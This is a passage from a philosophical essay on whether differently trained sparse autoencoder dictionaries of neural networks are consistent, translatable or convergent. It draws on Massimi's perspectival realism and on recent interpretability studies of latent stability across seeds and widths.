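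There is now evidence from larger networks, and it is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C again. Circuits found using common words differed in structure from those found using rarer words, as if the models handled the two by different mechanisms. But connections from one circuit also helped with the words used to find the others, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

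These circuits therefore look like different samples of one mechanism, and claims based on them need not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test circuits made of latents, and they leave open whether these would be more unique. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found, by contrast, that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This counts against the view that differences in structure never matter, but it does not obviously support relativism, because if two circuits give different outputs on some input, at most one matches the network there, and researchers can run the network to see which.

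The argument still threatens exclusive claims, such as the claim that a network computes XOR by one procedure and no other, when rival claims also match the network's results on every test anyone has run. Perspectival realists who treat a perfect score on these tests as knowledge must accept incompatible claims as true. They can avoid this by saying that a perfect score supports only the weaker claim that the network's activity fits the procedure, since it may also fit another. But then they must admit that nobody knows which exclusive claim is true, if any is. This concedes P1 for questions of this kind, but it does not affect claims such as "the network treats base64 digits differently from letters".

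## The reply that different dictionaries are consistent with one another

Perspectival realists can answer the charge of relativism case by case, by showing that each apparent contradiction is harmless or involves at least one false claim. A more general answer would be that sound dictionaries are consistent with one another, so nobody could learn contradictory things from them. Massimi has made two proposals about science that could support this answer, one about justification and one about how scientists with different perspectives check each other's claims.

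### Perspectival justification

Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, replies to Chakravartty that perspectivism should be a view about how people come to know things, not about what kind of facts they know. Massimi borrows a distinction from the epistemologist Ernest Sosa to explain how justification can depend on a perspective when truth does not. A belief is apt if it comes from a reliable source, and justified if it also coheres with the person's other beliefs, including beliefs about how far to trust their own senses and instruments.

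The demand for coherence is meant to prevent bootstrapping, a kind of circular reasoning. Suppose a physicist believes an electrometer's reading of a particle's charge. The physicist could then note that the reading matches the charge, repeat this many times, and conclude that the electrometer is reliable without ever having tested it. To avoid this, the physicist needs independent beliefs, for example about the wiring and calibration. A researcher reasons in a similar circle if they label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, then count the label's fit with those same texts as evidence for the dictionary.

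The distinction separates two of J. J. Thomson's beliefs. In 1897 he concluded that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles, but denied that these were electrons, which he took to be structures in the ether. His belief in charged particles came from reliable experiments, including two different ways of measuring the ratio of mass to charge, and later physicists kept it. They dropped his belief about the ether, which came from a speculative theory.

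On this account, researchers who count one base64 feature and researchers who count three can both be justified if each count comes from a reliable procedure and fits what they know about their dictionary's L0, training data and reconstruction error. This protects the independence thesis but gives no reason to expect dictionaries to agree.

### How one perspective checks another

Massimi asked for more than consistency in *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth* (2018), whose main ideas also appear in her 2017 handbook chapter. She gives a scientific perspective two roles. As a context of use, it sets standards that its own claims have to meet, such as experimental accuracy or success in new cases. As a context of assessment, people can use it to judge whether claims made in another perspective still meet that other perspective's standards.

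*Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* applies this account to biology and argues that a claim must meet the standards of its own perspective to be true across perspectives, but that meeting them is not enough. For example, astronomers once relied on the crystalline spheres of Greek astronomy to explain stable circular orbits and fit the observations. By Newton's time, the orbits had turned out to be elliptical, and gravity explained their stability better. On Massimi's account, the spheres failed by their own original standards, so they could be rejected without applying the standards of another perspective.

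Massimi's example of successful agreement is viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Hydrodynamics treats viscosity as a basic property of water, while statistical mechanics derives it from the average motion of molecules. Physicists can recover true claims about viscosity from the molecular description, even though the two theories use different vocabularies.

For dictionaries, the first requirement would be that researchers state in advance the standard a claim has to meet, for example that removing a certain latent will make certain tokens less likely. The second would be that someone using another dictionary can check the claim and find that it still meets that standard. Suppose the wide dictionary suggests that the network treats base64 digits and letters differently. The narrow dictionary has no latent for digits, but a researcher using it can examine its reconstruction errors.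 If the errors on digits differ systematically from the errors on letters, and adding this difference back changes the network's predictions in the expected way, the claim has passed a check made with a dictionary that would not have suggested it.

### Three grades of consistency

Whether two dictionaries are consistent depends on how much agreement we require. Let $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ be the strengths of the latents in dictionaries $A$ and $B$ for an activation $x$, and let $W_A$, $W_B$, $b_A$ and $b_B$ be their decoder directions and offsets. Consistency could mean any of the following.

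- Same reconstructions: for every activation, $W_A f_A(x) + b_A$ and $W_B f_B(x) + b_B$ are nearly equal.
- Same predictions under shared interventions: whenever researchers can make the same change to an activation with the latents of either dictionary, the claims they base on the two dictionaries predict the same effect on the network's output.
- Translation: a rule $T$ turns the strengths in one dictionary into the strengths in the other, so that $f_B(x) = T(f_A(x))$, and it continues to hold when researchers change the latents.

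The middle grade concerns predictions because two researchers who make exactly the same change to an activation will get the same output from the network, whichever dictionaries they used. Their dictionaries can be consistent or inconsistent only in the outputs they give each researcher reason to expect.

A translation that continues to hold under changes has to satisfy an equation that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states for causal models in general:

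$$T(\mathrm{Solve}(M^I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M_T^{I^T})$$

Here $M$ is a model in the first vocabulary, $M_T$ is the same model in the second, $I$ is an intervention, and $I^T$ is its translation. "Solve" means working out the values of all the variables. According to the equation, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the translated intervention.

A translation between two dictionaries is almost always available, but it is not very informative. If dictionary $A$ rebuilds an activation exactly from its latents' strengths, running the encoder of $B$ on the rebuilt activation gives the strengths in $B$, even if no latent in one dictionary resembles any latent in the other. A translation therefore shows that two dictionaries describe the network in related ways only if it is simpler than this, for example if each latent in one corresponds to a fixed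 weighted sum of a few latents in the other.

### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues illustrate the fusing of latents with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares. To compare the two numerically, suppose that the network has six directions of length one at right angles, $u_{\text{red}}$, $u_{\text{green}}$ and $u_{\text{blue}}$ for the colours and $v_{\text{circle}}$, $v_{\text{square}}$ and $v_{\text{triangle}}$ for the shapes. The six-latent dictionary contains these directions. The combined direction for colour $c$ and shape $s$ in the nine-latent dictionary is

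$$d_{cs} = \frac{u_c + v_s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length one.

An activation with blue and square both at strength 1 is $u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly, the six-latent one with two active latents of strength 1 and the nine-latent one with a single active latent of strength $\sqrt{2}$. But the usual sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and about $1.41\lambda$ for the second, so training would favour the combined latent.

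Now let blue have strength 2 and square strength 1. The squared length of the activation is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The six-latent dictionary is still exact. The best the blue-square latent can do alone is to take the strength $3/\sqrt{2}$, which rebuilds the activation with 1.5 of blue and 1.5 of square. The squared error is

$$(2 - 1.5)^2 + (1 - 1.5)^2 = 0.5$$

or 10% of the squared length. Using the blue-circle and blue-triangle latents as well can halve this to 0.25, but the reconstruction then contains some circle and some triangle, neither of which is in the activation. None of the nine latents can remove the error completely, because each adds colour and shape in equal amounts.

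The dictionaries also differ in which interventions they allow. With six latents, a researcher can set blue to zero and leave the square. With nine, setting the blue-square latent to zero removes the square too, and no other setting leaves a square without a colour. Both dictionaries do let the researcher turn a blue square into a red one. With six latents, she sets blue to zero and red to 1, and with nine, she sets the blue-square latent to zero and activates the red-square latent in its place.

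The dictionaries do not conflict over removing blue. Someone who has only the nine-latent dictionary can make no prediction about it, unless they add that the network has no separate representation of blue. But the example does show that agreement on shared interventions can be easy to achieve, because the fewer interventions two dictionaries share, the fewer places there are where they could conflict.

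Translating out of the nine-latent dictionary is easier than translating into it. The strength of blue is the sum of the three blue latents divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the same method works for any colour or shape. Translating into the dictionary takes more than addition, because the blue-square latent should be active only when blue and square are both present. For a single shape whose colour and form have equal strength, $\sqrt{2}$ times the smaller of the two strengths gives the latent's activation.

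Even this rule fails when there are two shapes. A blue square and a red circle produce the activation $u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$, and so do a red square and a blue circle. The nine-latent dictionary can rebuild this activation exactly in two ways, with the same penalty. A researcher who saw the blue-square and red-circle latents active might conclude that the network had recorded which shape was blue, but the activation doesn't contain that information. The six-latent dictionary would give no reason to draw this false conclusion.

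### Agreement that training guarantees

Consistency between two dictionaries is less impressive if it follows from how people train them. If one reconstruction is within $a$ of the activation and another is within $b$, the two are within $a + b$ of each other. Any two accurate dictionaries therefore reach the first grade of consistency, even if they list different features.

A similar worry arises when researchers train dictionaries together. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of latents for four language models with about a billion weights each, using a separate encoder and decoder for each model. An earlier method, SPARC, pools the models' signals to choose which latents are active. SPARC's latents had more strongly correlated activation strengths across models when the choice was pooled, but SharedSAE's did when each model's activations alone determined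 the choice. Ognev and colleagues explain that pooling makes latents active together "by construction", so the correlation partly reflects the pooling rather than the models. For one of the four models, a version of Gemma 3, the share of variance that SPARC explained dropped from 63% to 25% without pooling.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that dictionaries will agree about interventions. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on the activations of a network for astronomical images. The dictionary had 8,192 latents, with 32 active at a time, and left only 3.2% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, left 24.2% unexplained with the same number of components. Some of the dictionary's latents also seemed to register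 whether a mask marking detected objects was in its true place. But when the researchers steered the network with 15 such dictionaries, 13 did worse than a direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another. How well a dictionary reconstructed activations did not predict whether it would steer well.

Measures computed from latents' activity can also predict poorly what an intervention will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a latent's weight in a concept classifier with the effect attributable to steering with that latent. For the latents that one selection method picked, the attributable effect was typically 3–5% as large as the weight.

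Agreement on shared interventions is therefore a real test, as long as the predictions are made beforehand and cover many inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that steering can have different effects in different contexts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Two dictionaries might give the same prediction about removing a politeness latent in emails but different predictions about removing it in dialogue. The study examines whether a latent's effects follow a pattern across contexts even if they do not all push the output the same way, and a consistency test could check whether two dictionaries predict the same pattern.

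### Translations that lose information

The strongest evidence against close translation comes from separately trained dictionaries, such as those in which Leask and colleagues found many latents without a close match. They also replaced their meta-dictionary's directions with the most similar directions from an ordinary, narrower dictionary and retrained only the meta-dictionary's encoder, which made the fit only slightly worse. So the narrower dictionary's directions describe the wide dictionary's latents about as well as directions learned for the purpose, but neither set describes them completely.

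Translation between models has the same problem. Ognev and colleagues report that when latents from separately trained dictionaries are matched by how their activity correlates, only a minority can be paired. They also trained a shared dictionary, which does much better. When the latents were selected using only each model's own activations, it explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on one model each. In a stricter test, they used the latent strengths for one model to reconstruct another model's activations, which explained 74.9% of the variance on average. But they trained the dictionary to do exactly this, so its success shows that a common vocabulary is possible for these models, not that separately trained dictionaries already share one.

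Two descriptions do not contradict each other merely because one omits information that the other contains. A physicist cannot work out the motion of every molecule from the viscosity of water, but this does not make hydrodynamics contradict statistical mechanics. Massimi's account requires translating only the claims that a perspective supports, not every detail of its models. Similarly, the narrow dictionary's claim that a network registers base64 text can follow from the wide dictionary's latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII, even though nobody can recover those three latents from the single base64 latent.

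Translating between dictionaries can lose information, which causes problems when people do not notice the loss. In the coloured-shapes example, translating "blue at strength 2, square at strength 1" into the nine-latent dictionary and back gives 1.5 for both. This is acceptable as a rough summary, but it misstates the network's activation and no longer shows that colour is stronger than shape. If the network's next layer responds to blue only above a strength of 1.8, the error changes the predicted output. A perspectival realist who relies on translation therefore has to say how much error is acceptable for each claim.

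A translation can also match the right directions but get their signs wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an experiment on a small artificial network in which the latent that best matched a feature pointed largely the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82. The researchers first assumed that the two pointed the same way, so they turned the latent up. This pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off, and the measured effect was exactly 0. Once they recorded the sign of each match, they could steer in the right direction.

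### How much a translation may do

If translations lose information because they are too simple, one might allow more complicated ones. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that allowing any translation at all creates a problem. They studied causal abstraction. A simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the network have the same results as matching interventions on the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as aiming to find a causal abstraction of a network, so the result is relevant to dictionaries too.

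To test whether an algorithm fits a network, researchers rewrite each layer's activation in new coordinates with a reversible map. They assign some of the coordinates to each step of the algorithm, then test the match by replacing those coordinates' values with values from another input, as Méloux and colleagues did. Most studies allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the original ones.

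Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can pass perfectly on any network that solves it, under four further conditions. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to layers in the right order. Roughly speaking, an activation then identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can do most of the computation itself, by working out what the algorithm would do and choosing an activation that makes the network do it.

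Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. In one task, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order in which the two names appeared. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task, but a complicated map matched the algorithm almost perfectly even to randomly initialised models of every size.

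In the largest model, a complicated map did almost equally well at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This fits the view that the network represents the relevant information linearly, which Sutter and colleagues find appealing but say they cannot justify formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps may also learn part of the task.

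A small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs gave similar results. With linear maps, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the relevant steps happen early, but this difference disappeared with complicated maps. The most complicated map still scored over 80% on untrained versions of the network. But for one algorithm, which just copies the first input before computing the answer, scores stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

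The same danger exists for translations between dictionaries. If a translation can be arbitrarily complicated, its existence mainly shows that neither dictionary has lost much information about the activations. Allowing only linear translations again means assuming that simple relations are the ones that matter. In the coloured-shapes example, a linear rule translates the nine latents into the six, but translating the six back into the nine requires computing "blue and square", which is not linear. Two researchers who disagreed about whether to require linearity would therefore disagree about whether the dictionaries can be translated into each other.

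Another remedy does not assume linearity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match was poor. A map that had captured how the network tracks the order of names should not depend on the particular names. Researchers could test translations between dictionaries in the same way, by fitting them on one kind of text and one set of interventions and checking them on others. This would not rule out every contrived translation, but a contrived one would have to succeed in cases that were not used to fit it.

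Even an exact translation does not settle which units the network uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that a reversible translation preserves an exact causal abstraction, but that an exact abstraction does not show where in the network each step of the algorithm is represented. Showing that requires constructive abstraction, a stricter relation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own non-overlapping block of the network's variables. In the six-latent dictionary, three latents carry colour and the other three carry shape, but in the nine-latent dictionary every latent carries both. A researcher can still calculate colour and shape from the nine latents, but cannot remove blue alone because colour and shape have no separate blocks.

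### Consistent descriptions can all be false

Dictionaries could be consistent at every grade and still be wrong. In the toy case of two features and an L0 of 1, for example, training favours a first latent that tilts about 17 degrees towards the second feature. Two researchers who trained separate dictionaries with the same L0 could both arrive at this tilted latent. Their reconstructions would match, each latent in one dictionary would have an exact counterpart in the other, and both researchers would wrongly expect removing the first latent to affect only the first feature.

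Massimi's account allows for perspectives that are consistent with one another but share an error. Thomson's belief about electrons fitted well with what he and most of his contemporaries believed, including their mistaken belief in the ether. Assessing a claim from another perspective can expose an error only if that perspective does not contain the same error. Two dictionaries with the same L0, or trained on the same unrepresentative text, can likewise share an error that comparing them would not expose.

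Descriptions can also be made consistent in a way that would prevent any of them from being false. A perspectival realist could say that the nine-latent dictionary describes combinations and the six-latent one describes their parts, so neither describes the other's subject. *Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation* distinguishes norms of relevance, which determine what a model can be about, from norms of accuracy, which determine when it represents its subject correctly. The paper maintains that some theories must be able to turn out false and not just irrelevant. Chemists rejected phlogiston, the substance that things supposedly give off when they burn, because the theory was false, not because it belonged to some other subject. If every failed latent were accurate about a subject of its own, the truth thesis would be true of any dictionary.

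The consistency reply therefore defends the plurality thesis much better than it establishes the truth thesis. It shows how two researchers with very different latents can both have knowledge, provided their claims are true, but someone has to intervene to find out whether they are. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* suggests a suitable measure, which divides the change that an intervention causes in the intended feature by the average change in the others. When only the first feature is present in the toy case, removing the tilted latent takes away about 0.92 of that feature and also subtracts about 0.28 of the second, which was absent, so the ratio is about 3.3. Removing a correct latent would leave the second feature unchanged. Comparing the two researchers' dictionaries would not reveal this error, because both contain it.

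## The reply that different dictionaries converge on the same features

Two dictionaries made in different ways are less likely to share an error. If they still contain the same latents, perspectival realists can use that agreement to support the truth thesis, which they could not do with consistency alone.

### An unlikely coincidence

Ian Hacking gave a well-known version of the argument in the early 1980s. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dark dots called dense bodies, which might have been artefacts of the microscope. But a fluorescence microscope, which relies on quite different physics, shows dots in the same places. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same pattern and it was not in the platelets.

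William Wimsatt generalized the idea in the 1981 paper "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination". Something is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, and Wimsatt treated robustness as a mark of what is real. Besides finding agreement, one has to establish how far it extends and explain why it fails where it does.

For dictionaries, the argument could run as follows:

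1. Dictionaries that differ in random seed, width or training data have many latents in common.
2. If a latent were an artefact of one of these choices, it would probably change or disappear when researchers chose differently.
3. So if the common latents were artefacts, their recurrence would be an unlikely coincidence.
4. If they correspond to something in the network, their recurrence is to be expected.
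5. So their recurrence is evidence that they correspond to something in the network.

The second premise covers only the choices that researchers vary. All these dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, so they may not provide independent evidence. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because "something in the network" could be a regularity in the activations that the network never uses.

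Dictionaries can converge in two senses. They agree if they have latents in common, whatever else they contain. They approach a single final dictionary if their differences shrink as researchers increase width and training, until only one list of latents is left. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an idealised set of features is about a final dictionary, but the robustness argument needs only agreement. This helps perspectival realists, because a final dictionary might leave little that depends on perspective.

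Every pair of dictionaries in a set can share latents even if no latent is in all of them. For example, if one dictionary has latents A and B, another has B and C, and a third has C and A, then any two of them have half their latents in common, but no latent is in all three.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

The smallest change a researcher can make is to the random seed, the number that sets a dictionary's starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

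Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents passed. The figure was 30% for dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

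They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia with new seeds. About 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other dictionary, only about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. So some latents recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

Most latents had either a close partner in the other dictionary or a mostly unrelated one, and Paulo and Belrose call those without a close partner orphans. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some orphans were easy to interpret too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

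Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. Their evidence suggests that no single list is complete. It is still compatible with realism about the latents that do recur across dictionaries, although an instrumentalist would welcome the wording of their conclusion.

Leask and colleagues had found much more agreement, with close matches for 94% of latents at equal width. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier dictionaries of this kind were narrower and penalised the total strength of the latents. Their own main dictionaries use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. In their comparisons, overlap fell with greater width or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

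### Stable latents and shared regions

With more seeds, one can estimate how reproducible each latent is. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted latents from different dictionaries as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Much longer training, on up to ten billion tokens, lowered the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

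Removing the stable latents also did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than removing the unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. The result connects recurrence with what the network does, which makes the robustness argument's conclusion more interesting.

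Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether latents recur when the network has learned nothing. For dictionaries of a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and this held over a wide range of similarity cutoffs. The random network's latents could still score well for interpretability, as Heap and colleagues had found with other random networks. Recurrence therefore separates trained from random networks better than interpretability scores do, which supports the argument's second premise.

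Unstable latents are not necessarily noise. Individual ones rarely recurred across dictionaries, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 features. Eighty features had directions spread through the whole space, and the other twenty had directions that all lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the eighty almost every time, but latents for the other twenty reappeared with a new seed only about a quarter of the time.

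Suppose a network represents dates by their positions around a circle. One dictionary might divide the circle at the start of each month and another in the middle of each month, so both would capture the same circle but with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared regions are one source of instability and may not explain every case. Where they do, only the region is robust, and a realist who insists on one particular division of it goes beyond the evidence.

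### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues accept that seeds and widths change what a dictionary contains, and argue that a network may have a single correct list of features all the same. They call such features atomic. Their starting assumption, or postulate, is their strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, every activation $x$ equals $Az$, where the $M$ columns of $A$ are the features' directions and $z$ lists their strengths, at most $K$ of them above zero. The requirement that the directions be spread out means that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

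$$\lVert A v \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This condition lets one read the features off the activation. If $z$ and $z'$ both produced $x$, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and $A(z - z')$ would be zero. The inequality then makes $z$ and $z'$ equal.

If the inputs are varied enough, this postulate implies the uniqueness theorem, that an exact rival with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the original dictionary. The reason is easiest to see when $K = 2$. Activations from features 1 and 2 spread over one plane, and those from features 1 and 3 spread over another. The rival has to produce all of these activations from pairs of its own latents. Finitely many lines cannot cover a plane, so a different pair must span each plane. The two planes meet only in the line along feature 1, and the planes spanned by the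 rival's pairs can share that line only if the rival has a latent along it.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the drawback of having fewer latents by comparing a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who keeps seeing a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by coining "sidewalktree", but they would then need another word that subtracts the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own.

### The recovery principle

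The uniqueness theorem is about perfect dictionaries, and real ones are approximate and probably much too narrow. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers these. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active on an input from the training data, and number the features from the most common to the rarest. The features that come after the first $m$ have a combined probability of

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

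A dictionary of width $m$ recovers every feature for which $p_i \geq C\,T(m)$, where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The theorem requires the dictionary to use the correct limit $K$ and to have a reconstruction error within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. It also requires that, for any two features, each occurs often enough without the other.

As the width grows, the threshold $T(m)$ falls and rarer features exceed it, so wider dictionaries should add rarer features while keeping the most common ones. The principle does not cover latents below the threshold, which can vary with the seed. The theory is therefore compatible with the kind of disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

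The guarantee is weak, though. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of features sure to be recovered grows with the square root of the width, so a dictionary 32 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 5.7 times as many. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and think better theorems are possible. For now, the theory predicts that many latents will recur but not how many, so a result of 30% would have fit it almost as well as one of 70%.

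### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Nvidia's Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, for purposes such as search. The researchers trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

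One prediction of the postulate is that many latents in a narrow dictionary will have matches in every wider one. In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match at each of the five larger widths, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers compared how strongly latents were active on each text rather than their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. In simulations designed to make the postulate true, more than 90% of latents persisted by this measure at one typical setting, even with a cutoff of 0.8. The lower figures for real models could mean that the postulate is only roughly true of them, or that real features have a less convenient distribution than simulated ones.

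The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different data will share features common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries with 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text, including one that drew on Wikipedia and one that avoided it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had matches. For the baseline, principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%.

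That is a large gap, but the baseline is fairly easy to beat. Principal component analysis has to keep its directions at right angles, so changing one affects the others. Changing the seed on the same data is a better comparison for judging how much the data matter. In the Gemini model, 87.0% of latents still had matches after a seed change at a width of 4,096, and 54.5% did at 32,768. The widths differ from those in the data comparison, but the lower end of the 26–59% range suggests that training data affect the result considerably. Some of the agreement may reflect shared texts, because one of the five collections contained all the others.

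The last prediction is that a wide enough dictionary will contain broad features alongside the specific ones that fall under them. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, they chose the latent that identified it best on half of the data, then scored that latent on the other half. The score was higher when the latent picked out more of the category's members and fewer other items. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest widths.

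Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then reappeared at a larger size. In the Gemini model's 512-latent dictionary, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was still active on all the "ah" words, but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Separate latents now covered those three groups. With 131,072 latents, one latent was again active on at least 93% of the words in every group, and each group also had its own latent.

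To explain this, Peng and colleagues imagine a network with features for pets, cats and dogs, where a text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat" equally and a text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog" equally. If a dictionary has only one latent for these features, it does best with a blend that is active for both animals. With two latents, it does best with "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can have a latent for each feature only if two may be active at once. So a broad latent can vanish because the dictionary is too narrow or because its L0 is too low.

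L0 seems to have been the main cause of the dip for the letter "a". The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower dictionaries 128 active latents, as in the widest ones. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning that a low L0 produces wrong latents, and it suggests how the two base64 researchers might resolve their disagreement. A wider dictionary with a suitable L0 might have a latent for base64 in general as well as latents for digits and letters, in which case each researcher would have found part of the same list. But Dorrell's result implies that this would not happen with the standard loss, which the base64 dictionaries used.

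Even in the theory, broad and specific features are recoverable only in a limited sense. If feature $j$ is active only when feature $i$ is, then for any number $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two directions. Both sides give the same activation with the same features active, but the specific feature has a different direction on each side. One dictionary's latent for base64 digits might therefore point along "digit" while another's pointed along "digit minus some base64". The dictionaries would agree about when the feature was present and could disagree about what removing it would do.

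### Whether dictionaries converge or diverge with width

Paulo and Belrose say that dictionaries seem to diverge as they get larger, while Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to recover more of the same features. Much of the conflict disappears if we count latents as well as comparing percentages. Peng and colleagues report the following matches for the Gemini model.

| Width | Latents matched in a dictionary with another seed | Latents matched in every wider dictionary |
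|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The number of latents that recur with another seed rises about 38-fold from the narrowest of these dictionaries to the widest, while the percentage that recur falls. The number without a match rises much faster, from 42 to 14,912. So the wider dictionaries agree on more latents, as the recovery principle predicts, but show no sign yet of approaching a single final dictionary. If the atomic theory is right, the percentage should rise again as the width nears $M$, and should reach 100% there if training works perfectly. Such a rise would be much stronger evidence for the theory than any of its tests so far. The figure of about 70% comes from a width of 4,096, which the table shows is the most favourable of the three.

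Whether a latent recurs depends a lot on how common it is. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen latent that persisted was more common than a randomly chosen one that did not in about 80–92% of comparisons. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to recur with every seed, although some orphans were quite active too. The recovery principle predicts this, but so does the more mundane hypothesis that any method learns common patterns more reliably because it has more examples of them.

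Another comparison favours the theory more clearly. When Peng and colleagues clustered the same texts, increasing the number of clusters made every cluster smaller, but the wider dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as the narrow dictionaries and added specific latents.

Agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds can depend on L0, the number of latents active at once. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising L0 from 32 to 80 cut the share of latents that were stable across seeds from 62% to 50%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 is often too low in published dictionaries. If they are right, correcting it could reduce agreement between seeds, and researchers who chose L0 only to maximise agreement might get latents that recur reliably but are wrong.

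The percentages also depend on the rules for matching. Paulo and Belrose count a match only when the encoder and decoder weights both give the same partner, while the 54.5% in the table is based on decoder directions alone. This may partly explain why their figure, also for dictionaries with 32,768 latents, is lower, at 42%, but the two studies also used different kinds of model.

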